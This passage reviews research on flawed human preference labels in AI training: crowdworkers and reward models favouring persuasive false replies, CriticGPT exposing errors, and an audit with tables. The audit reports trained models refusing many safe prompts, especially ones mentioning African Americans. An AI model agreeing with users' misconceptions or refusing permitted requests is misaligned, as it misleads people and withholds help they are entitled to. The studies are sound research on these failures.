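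Sharma and colleagues also tested whether crowdworkers prefer true replies to persuasive false ones. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For each prompt, five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between a reply that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. The researchers had picked the false replies from thousands of attempts to make them persuasive. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, meaning those that Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

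Those labels are new and the false replies were unusually persuasive, so the experiment doesn't give an error rate for the 2022 data. But it shows that people who can't check a claim may reward a false one, as Anthropic's labelers had done with dead links. The preference model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on the 2022 data, scored the false reply higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

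In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI looked for errors in ChatGPT training data. They ran CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes, on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time.

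A second opinion alone would therefore have exposed few of the errors. But the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably accounts for some of the gap between 24% and 6%. The paper doesn't report how many answers were flagged. If CriticGPT flagged half of the "flawless" answers, contractors found serious problems in 12% of all the "flawless" answers. If it flagged a quarter, they found problems in 6%. The labels were also still checked against a contractor's judgment, although this contractor had more information. Since CriticGPT reported nonexistent problems more often than people did, it may have misled some contractors.

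For computer code, the researchers had a more reliable answer key because they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and record them. Other contractors from the pool that had trained ChatGPT then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each example. They caught substantially fewer bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

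### Why imperfect labels still train useful models

Random mistakes weaken a preference in the data without reversing it. Suppose that careful labelers would choose reply A with probability p, and that a share e of the labels, picked at random, record the opposite choice. The share of labels favoring A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If p is 90% and e is 25%, A still gets 70% of the labels. As long as e is below one half, A gets more labels than the alternative, and a reward model with enough data can learn to score it higher. More data doesn't correct mistakes that most labelers share.

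The auditors' training experiment shows how much a model can learn from flawed data. They chose three older language models because these had not had extensive safety training. They trained the models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons alone and then on the full dataset. The table shows how often each version refused the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution.

| Model | Unsafe prompts: helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts: full data | Safe prompts: helpfulness data only | Safe prompts: full data |
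|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61% | 0.1% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44% | 0.1% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 63% | 0.1% | 26% |

The models learned to refuse unsafe requests even though the auditors considered few of the chosen replies acceptable. They also learned to refuse many safe requests. The auditors detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry," so some of these apparent refusals may have expressed confusion instead of caution.

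Some of the damage came from the choice of prompts rather than the labels. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Some identity terms appear mostly in the red-teaming conversations, so a model can learn to associate them with harm even if every label is correct. When the auditors removed all comparisons whose prompts contained identity terms, two of the three models refused fewer safe prompts.

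Bad labels still harm training. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained only on the most doubtful fifth of Anthropic's comparisons did worse than guessing on the validation set, and that reversing those labels improved the models. GPT-4 had cleaned that validation set, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues found that critic models trained without inserted bugs performed much worse, and suspected this was because contractors agreed less on comparisons without those bugs.

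*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers should train only on comparisons where people agree, using a simulated figure learning to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the majority choice became the label. The simulator's reward formula supplied the correct answers. In the first round, the majority matched them on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Some mismatches were ties, which the formula never produced.

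The researchers then trained policies on 100 pairs chosen in three ways. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the formula.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and about as well for running. The lowest-agreement pairs did worst on all three tasks, so agreement mattered somewhat. Discarding doubtful labels didn't help in OpenAI's 2020 summarization work either, probably because close cases also carry information.

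The experiment's setting is quite different from that of language models. Each label combined up to 50 votes, so even the contested ones were probably more reliable than a single labeler's choice. The comparison also covers only one round of labeling, which had so few usable pairs that 27 appeared in both the highest and lowest groups.

Over the later rounds, agreement rose from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. The policies trained on people's labels started out ahead of those trained on the formula's labels but ended up behind. For standing, the policies trained on people's labels averaged 0.61 after the last round of labeling, compared with 0.96 for those trained on the formula's labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people were less able to guide the figure once its movements were close to the goal.
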